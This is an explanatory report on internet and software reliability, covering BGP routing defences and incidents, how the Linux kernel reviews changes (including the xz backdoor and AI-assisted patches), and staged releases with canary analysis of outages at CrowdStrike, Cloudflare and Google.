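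The newer defences have barely begun to spread. Herdes and colleagues at the network company Cloudflare found only 67 neighbouring networks that set the "only to customer" mark over three months in 2026. The number of autonomous systems with an ASPA record rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, according to APNIC's *rpkis 2025 year in review* (2026). Ipregistry puts their share at 2.54% in July 2026. Few networks use these records to check routes yet.

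Origin validation is more effective than the number of participants suggests, because many of the largest carriers use it and a route they discard does not spread easily. Kentik found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. On 16 June 2026, in a near-repeat of the YouTube case, the Indian carrier Rcom announced Telegram's prefixes to carry out a government block, and the routes leaked abroad. *When Local Blocks Go Global* (Madory, 2026) reports that one of the false routes reached only 1.6% of Kentik's observation points, probably because Telegram had signed its prefixes.

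Even so, Telegram lost some traffic in several countries. It tried to recover by announcing more specific routes, but about nine hours after the first hijack Rcom began announcing those too. Madory concluded that the hijack would have stayed inside India if Rcom's only international provider and two other Indian networks had discarded invalid routes. Telegram had signed its routes, but the protection this gave depended on companies with which it may have had no contract.

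A network that checks routes still depends on other networks to check theirs. If it discards a false /24 but keeps the true /22 that covers the same addresses, it sends traffic along the /22 to the next network. If that network has accepted the false /24, it diverts the traffic along the false route, while the first network's routing table looks correct. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*, call this stealthy hijacking and found a case that lasted throughout their two-month study. The African carrier SEACOM discarded an unauthorised route to part of a Singaporean network's addresses, but its traffic to those addresses still went to the wrong network because it passed through an Italian carrier that had accepted the route.

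Chen and colleagues also modelled the whole internet, using 8.3 billion routes and the 7,275 networks, out of 77,600, that appeared to filter in March 2025. They calculated how often a random network would lose traffic to a random hijacker who announced a more specific route. Filtering cut the chance of an ordinary hijack by 57.5%, to 41.9%, but added a 14.1% chance of a stealthy one. The combined chance was about 56%, compared with nearly 99% without filtering. For false routes of the same size as the true one, the chance of an ordinary hijack fell by 70.1%, to 10.6%.

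These results come from a model, but Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) followed real paths in *Beyond the Next Hop*. Between April and July 2026 they ran 169.5 million traceroutes, which list the routers that a packet passes, towards prefixes with invalid announcements in IPv6, the newer address format. The share heading for an invalid origin fell from 17.9% to 14.0%. Angola Cables, a carrier, appears to have tightened its filtering in late April, and the share of prefixes with traffic going through it to an invalid origin fell from 45.4% to 20.1% the next day, and later to 5.0%.

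An invalid route is often only a clerical error. Tian and colleagues found 85 invalid prefixes that drew traffic from more than half of the networks they measured. In 67 of these cases, the holder had announced a more specific route than its own record allowed or used another of its autonomous systems. Discarding such a route can cut customers off from a legitimate destination, particularly when there is no alternative route. That may be why some operators make exceptions and why invalid routes persist. The Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* counts over 6,000 a day, with no meaningful decline.

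An operator that filters risks complaints from its own customers, while much of the benefit goes to other networks. Filtering works best when the few carriers that connect the other networks adopt it.

### Two failures at Cloudflare

Cloudflare delivers and protects websites for other companies, and its engineers have long campaigned for better routing security. In 2026 it caused two routing incidents. Its own reports, which are unusually detailed, are the main source for both.

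On 22 January 2026, Cloudflare wanted its routers in Miami to stop announcing addresses that belonged to its data centre in Bogotá. Its automation system deleted the list of Bogotá addresses from several rules about which routes to announce. Each rule had applied only to internal routes on that list. Without the list, it applied to every internal route, and on those routers "internal" included routes that Cloudflare had learned from other networks and distributed within its own. For example, Cloudflare passed routes from Meta, a peer, to Lumen, one of its providers (Herdes and Strickx, 2026, *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*).

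The leak began when the automation ran on a single router and ended 25 minutes later, when an operator undid the change by hand. Traffic for other companies went to Miami and congested the link to Atlanta. At the peak, Cloudflare's firewalls discarded about 12 gigabits a second because the traffic was not meant for Cloudflare or its customers. Origin validation could not have helped, since Meta was still the true origin of its routes. Cloudflare planned to add a rule that explicitly blocks routes from peers and providers, test automatically for empty conditions in its policies, and adopt the "only to customer" attribute. A similar error had caused an outage at the company in 2020.

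The second incident affected customers who bring their own address prefixes and let Cloudflare announce them. Staff removed these prefixes by hand when customers asked. Cloudflare considered this manual work risky, so engineers wrote a cleanup job to replace it as part of a programme to make changes safer. The job was supposed to request only the prefixes awaiting deletion, but it sent that filter with an empty value. The server ignored the filter and returned every customer prefix, and the job began deleting them all.

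*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the job ran for 50 minutes and withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes before an engineer stopped it. The damage was limited mainly because the job worked through the prefixes gradually. Some customers restored their routes themselves. For about 300 prefixes, however, the job had also deleted settings on Cloudflare's machines, and the last of these prefixes came back just over five hours after the first withdrawals. One customer, the hosting service Laravel, found its prefixes locked and was offline for about three and a quarter hours (Laravel, 2026).

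The faulty code had been in Cloudflare's codebase, undetected, since 5 February. Engineers had tested what happened when a customer removed a prefix, but not when the job acted on its own, and their test data was not realistic enough to reveal the problem. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) argues that cleanup is always dangerous because people are rarely certain that something is no longer in use. The failure also fits Perrow's warning that safety measures introduce new interactions.

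Both incidents came from a condition that matched everything when it was empty. Other networks could have caught the January leak with the newer checks, but they could do nothing about the February withdrawals. A network is entitled to withdraw its own routes, as Facebook did by accident in 2021, and none of the six checks detects that. Only Cloudflare could have known that the withdrawals were a mistake. It has proposed a limit inside its own systems that would halt any process withdrawing prefixes unusually fast or widely.

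### When one bad message closes a connection

Two neighbouring routers exchange routes over a long-lived connection called a *session*. Under the original BGP standard, a router that received one malformed message had to reset the session and discard every route it had learned from that neighbour, which could include hundreds of thousands of good ones.

The damage could also appear far from its source. BGP lets engineers add optional attributes, and routers that do not recognise one are expected to pass it on. A malformed attribute can cross many networks without trouble until it reaches routers that read it, which then reset their sessions with neighbours that only forwarded it.

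A 2015 standard, RFC 7606, narrowed how routers respond to malformed messages. For most malformed attributes, a router now treats the affected routes as withdrawn and keeps the session open, which limits the loss to the routes in the bad message. For some less important attributes, it drops only the attribute. It still resets the session if the error is severe enough. These limits apply only on routers whose software follows the newer rule correctly.

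On 20 May 2025, a carrier, probably in Asia, sent out routes with a corrupt attribute that networks normally use only internally. Routers running Juniper's software passed the routes on with the attribute intact, and routers running Arista's reset their sessions when they received them. *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability* (2025) counted around 100 affected networks, some of which probably lost their connection for up to ten minutes. One monitoring service, which usually receives 20,000 to 30,000 routing messages a second, received well over 150,000 a second.

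Five months later, on 24 October 2025, the "only to customer" attribute, which is meant to prevent route leaks, caused the same kind of trouble. Routing software at internet exchanges sent it on with the wrong length, according to INEX (2025), an exchange operator. Qrator's *The case of mysterious BGP session resets* shows how this kind of error arises. The attribute is four bytes long, and the sender had written that length in one byte. A wrongly set flag made routers read the next byte as part of the length, which they took to be 1,024. Newer software dropped the affected route, while some older software reset the session.

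Incidents like these had already led some carriers to strip unfamiliar attributes from every route. When Herdes and colleagues announced two test prefixes carrying the "only to customer" mark, it was missing from 33.1% of the IPv4 paths they observed and 17% of the IPv6 paths. Two of the world's largest carriers, Arelion and GTT, appeared in nearly all of the paths where the mark was missing. Both confirmed that they had been removing it as a precaution after error-handling incidents. Removing it protected their neighbours from resets but also disabled a defence against leaks for networks further along. Arelion began preserving the mark soon after Cloudflare contacted it, but GTT was still removing it in August 2026.

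## How the Linux kernel takes in changes no one can review as a whole

Like network operators deciding which routes to accept from strangers, kernel developers decide which code to accept, but whatever they accept becomes part of one program that runs on billions of devices. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* that Linux 7.3, released on 18 October 2026, took in 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them first-time contributors. That is about 300 changes a day over a nine-week cycle. No one reads them all, so the developers split the reviewing among many people and rely heavily on users to report what the reviewers missed.

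### A patch's route to a release

Suppose an engineer writes a power-saving feature for a wireless chip's driver. She sends it to a public mailing list as a *patch*, a text listing the lines to add and remove, and other developers criticise it there. Once the maintainer for wireless drivers is satisfied, he adds the patch to his own copy of the kernel's source. The networking maintainer pulls his changes into her copy, and Torvalds later pulls hers into the official version, the *mainline*.

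Torvalds is the only person who can merge code into the mainline, but he selects very little of it himself. For version 2.6.38, released in 2011, he chose 112 of more than 9,500 patches directly, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*. For the rest, he generally trusts the maintainers who send him code, and they trust the maintainers below them, so people above the lowest level mostly judge their colleagues and only sometimes the code. Developers call this the chain of trust.

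Reviewing patches one at a time cannot show how they behave together, so developers combine the maintainers' copies into a test version, *linux-next*, which approximates what the mainline will be a few weeks later. If the wireless patch uses a function that someone elsewhere in the kernel has just changed, the conflict should show up in *linux-next*.

Each cycle starts with a *merge window* of about two weeks, when Torvalds accepts new features. After that he publishes a test version, or *release candidate*, about once a week and accepts almost nothing but fixes. There are usually six to nine candidates. Whether the release is ready depends mainly on the list of known *regressions*, things that worked before a change and no longer work after it. Most releases still go out with a handful of regressions, because a delay would let more changes pile up for the next merge window and cause more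 of them.

A separate team then issues small updates to the release. The team accepts only fixes for significant bugs that are already fixed in the mainline, so users do not lose a fix when they move to the next version. Most versions get these updates for a little longer than one cycle, though a few *long-term* versions get them for years.

### The "no regressions" rule

About two decades ago, Torvalds introduced the rule that when an update breaks something people use, developers must either repair the damage quickly or *revert* (undo) the change. The rule applies even if the change was correct or the program it broke had been relying on a bug. At the time, developers were trying to make computers sleep and wake reliably, but a fix for one machine kept breaking another, so it was hard to tell whether the kernel was getting better.

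The Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions* collects Linus Torvalds's messages about regressions and sets deadlines for fixing them. Once someone has identified the change responsible, developers should fix a severe regression within two or three days and most others within two weeks. They should always consider reverting the change, which is often the quickest and least dangerous fix. The author can submit an improved version later.

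In September 2019, just before releasing version 5.3, Torvalds reverted a change that had made the ext4 file system's disk access more efficient, as its author intended. The kernel gathered randomness partly from the timing of disk activity, and with less activity at least one computer ran short of random numbers while starting up and waited for them indefinitely. The change had exposed an existing defect in a different part of the kernel. Torvalds reverted it anyway, because the computer had started with the old kernel and would not start with the new one.

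Developers can apply the rule without understanding why a change caused trouble. They could never list everything that users' programs depend on, since many of those programs are private and some depend on accidental behaviour. So they promise to preserve the behaviour that users observe, and users test this promise every time they update. Developers may change anything that no user notices. They constantly make such changes inside the kernel, but whoever changes a function must also update all the code that calls it.

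The promise also makes people more willing to update, which Torvalds says is its purpose. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reporting regressions* points out that users who stay on abandoned versions miss fixes for known security problems. When people update early, they also find regressions while the responsible change is still recent and easy to undo.

All this puts heavy demands on developers, who have to put regressions ahead of nearly all other work and cannot easily remove a mistake once programs depend on it. Some of the kernel's status files still contain fields that always read zero, because programs that parse those files would break if the fields disappeared. Torvalds accepts that a bug programs depend on becomes, in effect, a feature. He allows very few regressions to stand, mainly those needed to close a serious security hole and those discovered only years later, when most people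 may rely on the new behaviour.

The evidence that the rule makes failures rarer is mostly Torvalds's own account of development before and after it, and there is no version of Linux developed without the rule for comparison. For the rule to work, someone has to notice the damage, report it, and make sure that developers do not forget it. Thorsten Leemhuis keeps track of the reports as an unpaid volunteer, using a program he wrote because earlier attempts to do it by hand had worn people out. A computer that will not start easily meets these conditions, but a change that quietly opens a security hole breaks nobody's programs, so the rule does not catch it.

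### Finding the guilty change

A user with a regression may know only that version 7.2 worked and 7.3 does not. *Bisection* finds the responsible change without anyone reading the thousands in between. The user builds and tests a version from the middle of the history. If it works, a later change caused the fault, and if it fails, the fault was already there. Either result rules out about half the changes, and the user repeats the test on the other half.

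A typical release a few years ago had 13,000 changes. The first test leaves 6,500 suspects, the next leaves 3,250, and after 13 tests one or two remain, so the search takes about 14 tests. The number of tests grows slowly because it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of changes, rounded up. Version 7.3 has over 5,000 more changes but needs only one more test. At 20 minutes a test, searching version 7.3 would take five hours.

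Bisection needs a fault that the user can reproduce. If a computer freezes on only half of its starts, one successful start proves little, and a wrong answer at any step sends the search into the wrong half of the remaining versions. The user would need seven clean starts in a row to bring the chance of wrongly clearing a faulty version below 1%. The versions being tested also have to build and run, so kernel developers expect every patch in a series to leave the kernel working.

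The search finds the change that exposed a fault, which is not always the change that contains it. In the 2019 case, it pointed to the ext4 patch. Knowing which change exposed the fault is enough for a developer who only wants to get users' computers working again.

### Automated testing and long-lived bugs

Users report only the faults they run into. To find others, Google has run *syzbot* since 2017, which tests current kernels around the clock by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs. The fuzzer generates short programs that make odd sequences of requests to the kernel, and it records which kernel code each program reaches. It keeps any program that reaches new code and makes variations on it. Extra checks in the test kernel detect errors such as using memory the kernel has already released, even if nothing crashes. Syzbot then emails the relevant developers,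 often with a small program that reproduces the fault, and can run a bisection automatically.

By 2025 syzbot's public dashboard listed more than 5,000 fixed bugs in the mainline kernel and more than 1,000 that were still open. Finding bugs had evidently become easier than fixing them. Fuzzing also misses many bugs, because it detects crashes, hangs and memory errors but usually not incorrect results. And since syzbot runs mostly on virtual machines, it barely tests many of the drivers that make up most of the source.

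Drivers need to be tested on real hardware. KernelCI, a Linux Foundation project, boots new kernels on devices in labs run by several organisations, and Intel's kernel test robot builds patches from the mailing lists in many configurations. But these shared test systems have only a small part of the hardware people run Linux on. According to OpenNET's *Релиз ядра Linux 7.3* (2026), about 44% of the changes in that release are in device drivers, so for many of these changes, the first thorough test comes from someone who owns the device.

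Many bugs survive all this for years. *Security bug lifetime* (2016), by the kernel security developer Kees Cook, traced several hundred security flaws to the changes that introduced them and found that they had lasted about five years on average. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average* (2026), by Jenny Guanni Qu, did the same for some 125,000 bugs of all kinds, using the tag that developers add to a fix to name the change that introduced the bug. The average was 2.1 years, and one bug had lasted more than 20. Both averages are probably too low, since neither includes bugs that nobody has found.

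### The xz backdoor

The chain of trust depends on the honesty of the people in it. In 2024 an attacker nearly exploited the same weakness in xz, a compression tool that is separate from the kernel but comes with most Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it alone as an unpaid hobby. From late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful patches. In 2022 other accounts, probably belonging to the same attacker, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. He did, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

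In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of xz with a backdoor. The harmful code was in files that looked like test data, and part of the script that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, where few reviewers would look. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads xz's code, so the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands remotely.

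Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor in xz by accident. During speed tests, he noticed that remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

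Freund noticed a half-second delay and then traced its cause, which gives some hope that people can catch hidden faults from a system's outward behaviour. But it is thin evidence that this works reliably, because a faster backdoor might have escaped him. The attacker, Jia Tan, also came close to being listed as a maintainer of the kernel's own xz code. Collin had proposed this nine days before Freund's announcement, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

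### AI-found bugs and AI-written patches

The chain of trust also needs reviewers with enough time, and in 2026 they had much more to review. The figures for 6.16 come from *Some 6.16 development statistics* (Corbet, 2025).

| Version | Released | Changes | Developers | First-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.16 | July 2025 | 14,639 | 2,057 | 310 |
| 7.0 | April 2026 | 14,251 | 2,362 | 489 |
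| 7.3 | October 2026 | 18,765 | 3,021 | 807 |

AI tools explain part of the growth, but it is unclear how much. Torvalds suggested that AI might not be the only cause of the record merge window for 7.4, and Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*, mentions that another factor may be that people expect 7.4 to become a long-term version. When an earlier test version was unusually large, Torvalds blamed AI, mostly in jest. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that nobody had counted the AI-assisted patches, even though developers already label them.

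Each Linux release in much of the 6.x series fixed roughly 500 CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue of security flaws. The count passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, which attributes the rise mainly to people searching the source code with AI tools. Most of these flaws were presumably there already, so finding them is a gain. But many are minor faults in obscure drivers, and some reported flaws do not exist, which maintainers can't tell without examining the reports.

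During the 7.3 cycle, Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, accepted 648 patches for the next version and 632 in the stream of fixes. He estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 were low-priority fixes and clean-ups produced with AI. He described the networking maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". They were using several AI models to help with review, but he cautioned that the models could help only to a limited extent.

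At their 2025 summit, maintainers agreed that a human must answer for every patch. The resulting policy came out with version 7.0, but Sasha Levin, who had pushed for it, did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI tools from signing patches because only a person can legally certify the right to contribute the code. The submitter must review all of the generated code, disclose the use of AI and take full responsibility.

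The policy is stricter about bugs that an AI tool finds. For anything beyond a trivial bug, the tool must try to write a program that demonstrates the fault, and stop if the fault is not real. It must then write and test a fix, and state anything it could not do. It may not send the report itself. These steps shift some of the checking from the maintainer to the person who ran the tool.

Disclosure used to include the name of the model. In July 2026, Brauner's patch *coding-assistants* (2026) reduced this to a statement that the contributor had used a large language model. Brauner argued that the names were free advertising and added little or no useful information. Without them, however, maintainers can no longer use the label to find out whether one model's patches cause more regressions than others.

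The pressure on kernel maintainers may be easing. In August 2026 Torvalds called oversized release candidates a "new normal" and attributed the volume of fixes to AI review tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. By November he saw signs that the number of AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). One sign was that BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small user-supplied programs, had received more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. A fix saves a maintainer more work than a report does, but someone still has to review it, and BPF is a small sample of the kernel.

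### Windows fixes and the outages of November 2026

Microsoft is under similar pressure. It publishes most Windows security fixes on one Tuesday a month, and the September 2026 batch set a record. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Microsoft Rushes Emergency Windows 11 Patches After Record Patch Tuesday* that the batch also caused problems with remote desktop connections, virtual machines and USB audio, and that Microsoft had to issue an emergency update.

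Companies that run Windows can wait before installing fixes, but waiting has become riskier because attackers now exploit newly published flaws sooner. Writing for Microsoft in *Building a risk-based patching response for Windows Server*, Hinnant (2026) warns that a standard 30-day delay can be too long for the most dangerous flaws. He advises against installing every fix at once and recommends matching the speed to the risk, while keeping the testing and recovery plans that prevent outages.

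In November 2026 several large organisations had outages within a week. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and said authorities believed the cause was companies patching security flaws on a much larger scale than before. This explanation is plausible, because people make more mistakes when they have less time to prepare a patch, and the September update had shown that security fixes can do damage.

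The published causes give it little support. Microsoft's email service Exchange Online, with 450 million users, was down for nearly a day because of two bugs in the company's network software. One had gone unnoticed for three months. The other had appeared only the day before, which would fit a hurried change, but Deutscher's account doesn't connect it to a security fix. At the Federal Aviation Administration, a router problem in Arkansas disrupted radar data and led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. United Airlines and Apple cited technical problems, and officials gave no cause for the failure of an internal network at the National Security Agency.

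A cluster of outages in one week could also be a coincidence. To test Clayton's claim, investigators would need to know what had changed on each system shortly before it failed, and whether the change was a security fix.

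## Staged releases and rollback

After an outage, engineers usually start by asking what changed, and they often find the cause that way. Treynor Sloss (2017), in *Tenets of SRE*, attributed roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. He based the estimate on the experience of Google's reliability engineering group, which he founded, but he published no data with it.

*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) reviews all 103 reports that Google's engineers had written on large network failures over two years. In nearly 70 cases, planned work such as an upgrade or a configuration change was under way on the equipment that failed, though the work was not always the cause. Engineers wrote a report only the first time a particular failure occurred, so the reports do not show how often each kind happened.

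Both figures are about a decade old. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) gives a newer one, also from Google: planned operations caused at least 58% of outages in the company's data-centre networks since 2018. The three figures count different things, so we can't tell from them whether changes have become safer. Changes also don't always cause most of the harm. In *Incidents*, an essay that ranks triggers by their effect on customers, changes were the most common trigger but accounted for only about a third of the harm.

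Unlike a lightning strike on a power line, a change to a system begins when and where its operators choose. In a *staged release*, they apply the change to a small share of machines or users first and extend it only while measurements stay acceptable.

### From canary to full release

Suppose a company wants to install a new version of a program on a million machines. Engineers first decide what they will measure, such as crashes, errors and response times, and how bad a reading must be to stop the release. They then install the new version on perhaps 1% of the machines. This first group is called the *canary*, after the birds miners carried to warn them of poisonous gas.

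Engineers compare the canary with a control group of similar machines that still run the old version. The canary's own readings from the day before would be a less reliable baseline, because traffic varies by hour and day of the week. A careful team also restarts the control machines when it updates the canary, because a program can run differently for a while after a restart.

The engineers then wait for a period often called *bake time*. A crash may show up in seconds, but a program that slowly uses up memory may take days to fail, and a fault in a weekly job stays hidden until the job runs. If the canary stays healthy, the engineers widen the release to perhaps 10%, then 50%, then everyone, with a wait at each step. If it doesn't, software automatically returns the machines to the last version known to work, which is called a *rollback*.

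Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a staged release system. Each team defines the measurements that indicate success or failure, the release schedule, and what to do if a step fails. New software goes to employees first, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. Some teams tolerate very few errors, which catches more faults but also stops some harmless releases.

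Companies that run Windows can stage Microsoft's updates themselves by sorting their computers into *update rings*. A typical company might send an update to its technical staff on the day of release, to volunteers from each department a few days later, and to everyone else after a week or two. Rings work best if the early ones include every important type of computer and program in the company.

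Engineers can stage a release and roll it back without fully understanding the change, but they do have to measure its effects. Liu and colleagues warn that a gradual release without close monitoring does not improve safety, because the service can get worse at each step without anyone stopping the release.

### What a healthy canary proves

Suppose a new version crashes one machine in 1,000. If the machines are independent, the chance that all *n* machines in the canary escape is 0.999^*n*. A canary of 1,000 machines therefore has about a 63% chance of revealing the fault, and a canary of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. More generally, a fault that affects a share *p* of machines shows up at least once among *n* machines with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

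Engineers can also use a canary with no failures to calculate an upper limit on the fault rate. They find the rate *p* at which *n* machines would have only a 5% chance of all running without a failure, by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the answer is close to 3/*n*. If 3,000 machines run without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A fault just under that limit could still crash nearly 10,000 machines in a fleet of ten million.

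Faults are harder to detect when some machines crash anyway. Suppose one machine in 1,000 crashes on a given day under the old version, and the new version doubles that rate. In a canary of 10,000 machines, engineers would expect 20 crashes a day, against 10 in a control group of the same size. Chance alone often produces a gap of five or so, so the result would be suggestive but not clear. With 100,000 machines in each group, the expected counts would be 200 and 100, and chance could hardly explain the difference.

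These calculations assume that the canary runs under the same conditions as the rest of the fleet will. If a fault is triggered only by something that doesn't occur during the test, such as the date 29 February, the canary will look healthy however large it is.

The machines also have to be independent. Suppose every customer has the same number of machines, and a fault affects every machine at one customer in 100. A canary of 3,000 machines picked at random from the fleet would almost certainly include some affected ones. But if all 3,000 belong to three customers, the canary has a 97% chance of missing the fault, the same as a canary of three machines picked at random.

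Some faults appear only after a change has spread widely. At Google, an automated process once sent new settings to the software that controls a network but not to the network's switches. The mismatch made the switches divide traffic equally between links of unequal speed. This did no visible harm until the new settings had reached enough of the network to overload the slower links, so a small canary could not have revealed the fault.

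### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Part of CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs inside the Windows kernel so that it can watch for attacks across the whole computer. If that part crashes, Windows crashes too. On 19 July 2024, a faulty Falcon update disabled millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024).

CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company used a faster route to send out the rules that Falcon uses to recognise new kinds of attack. It called these rules content. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that an automatic validator checked this content, which then went to customers without a staged release. Customers who had stayed on older versions of the software still received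 it.

The defect dated from February, when CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields. The code that applied these rules supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule, including those in the engineers' test cases, accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The new type passed a stress test in March, and four rules that used it worked properly in March and April.

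One of two new rules released on 19 July required a specific value in the twenty-first field. The validator approved it because it was wrongly designed on the basis that Falcon would supply 21 values. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the failure to the mismatch between the number of values expected and supplied, a missing check on the length of the list, and the lack of a test for that field.

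The CrowdStrike failure is a clear case of a missing trigger. If three million computers had run the earlier rules without a crash, the 3/*n* bound would have put the fault rate below one in a million. The new rule seems to have crashed nearly every computer that ran it. A canary release to a handful of machines would therefore have exposed the fault, as long as CrowdStrike had tested the new rule itself and not relied on the success of earlier ones.

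CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of computers were back online.

The company now sends each new rule to a canary, then to larger and larger rings, and waits at each step to collect measurements. Customers can decide when and where they receive content. Falcon also checks the length of the list before reading from it, so a similar mismatch should no longer crash a computer even if it gets through every stage.

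### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 began when engineers changed a database's permissions to make one person's bad query less likely to affect other users. They started applying the new permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, one part of the database at a time. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes what followed.

Every five minutes, a program queried this database to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detector, a machine-learning model that estimates whether a request to a website comes from a person or from software. The file listed the model's *features*, the traits of a request that it uses to make this estimate. The query looked up a table's columns without specifying a database, because until then it had access to only one. The new permissions gave it access to a second database with the same columns, so the list filled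 with duplicates and more than doubled in length.

Cloudflare distributed the file across its whole network, as it did with every new version, so that the detector could keep up with attackers. The software that handled customers' traffic had set aside memory for up to 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in normal use. The new file listed more than 200, and the code had no way to recover from the error, so the software crashed and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. An older version of the software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked real people.

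Engineers had trouble finding the cause because the failure came and went. If the query ran on a part of the database with the old permissions, it produced a good file and the network recovered. Five minutes later it might run on an updated part and bring the network down again. Internal errors rarely look like this, so the engineers suspected an attack. An attack seemed more likely when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time.

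By 13:37 the engineers were confident the file was the cause. They stopped production of new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had sent out an old one that worked. Most traffic then recovered, though some services took until 17:06.

Cloudflare had staged the change to the database but not the file that the database produced. Checks on the database would not have helped much, since it was returning correct answers to the query it received. The damage appeared in a different system, and the gradual change made it harder to trace. According to a summary in SRE Weekly, the engineer Lorin Hochstein had warned that a slow rollout can make a fault harder to detect.

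### The second outage and the repairs

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a newly announced flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The flaw let attackers run their own commands on a server without logging in, and React's developers gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to TechInformed. Cloudflare needed to inspect more of each request to detect attacks, and its engineers released that change in stages.

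During the release, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time, so they turned it off using a different system, which sent settings to every server within seconds. The command used a *kill switch*, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. No one had ever used it on this type of rule, and doing so exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that websites accounting for about 28% of its traffic failed for about 25 minutes, until engineers reversed the change.

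The damage came from a small extra change that seemed too minor to need the same care as the staged change to the security system, which did no harm. After the November outage, Cloudflare had planned to stage such settings, but it had not finished the work.

Cloudflare then gave the repairs priority over all other engineering, under a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", and completed them by the start of May 2026. The main addition, Snapstone, packages a settings change, releases it gradually, monitors the effects and automatically rolls it back if necessary. Teams can use it to release a data file or a single switch, and no longer have to build their own release process.

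Engineers also reviewed what each critical service does when it receives data it cannot read. Where possible, the service now keeps using the last good version. If there isn't one, it may let traffic through with reduced protection or refuse it, depending on which would do less harm. With this change, the November file would only have left the bot detector slightly out of date.

During the outages, some of Cloudflare's engineers could not reach the tools they needed, because the company protects its tools with its own products and those had failed too. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to log in to 18 key services. More than 200 people practised using the backups on 7 April 2026.

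Cloudflare says the completed work would have prevented both outages, which is plausible because both faults caused errors as soon as they reached live traffic. But the company designed the repairs with those two failures in mind, so preventing them is a fairly easy test. The routing incidents of January and February 2026 happened while the programme was still under way.

### Results from Google's networks

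Google's engineers put a layer of software between its data-centre networks and the many programs that change them. The layer limits how many changes run at once, monitors the network's health, and stops or reverses some changes when problems arise. Before most work, engineers must divert traffic away from the equipment. The layer blocks the diversion if it would leave the rest of the network with too little capacity, much as grid operators keep spare capacity in case a line fails.

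In one case, a bug changed the planned settings for all of Google's data-centre networks, and automated programs tried to reconfigure all the switches. The new layer let only a few of these changes through and alerted staff to the growing queue. The few changes that went through caused no congestion because traffic had already moved away from the affected switches.

Liu and colleagues counted serious incidents triggered by planned operations and adjusted for the growth of the network. They found 73% fewer incidents in 2022 than in 2018, and the total duration was 82% lower. But total duration in 2019 was nearly six times as high as in 2018, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting year.

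The researchers could not run a controlled trial. Customers would not have accepted one, and because a few outages are far larger than the rest, a trial would have taken several years. They judged that monitoring, automatic stopping and limits on the rate of change had helped or could have helped in 74% of the outages. These are the designers' own judgements, though Google requires engineers to recreate outages in a test environment to check that new protections work. The figures also combine several measures, so they do not show how much staged releases would achieve alone.

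### Approval boards, and the effect of AI coding tools

Many organisations try to prevent bad changes by requiring approval from a senior manager or a *change advisory board*, a committee outside the team that wrote the change. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who develop software, studied this practice in 2019. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports no evidence that formal outside review was associated with a lower rate of failed changes.

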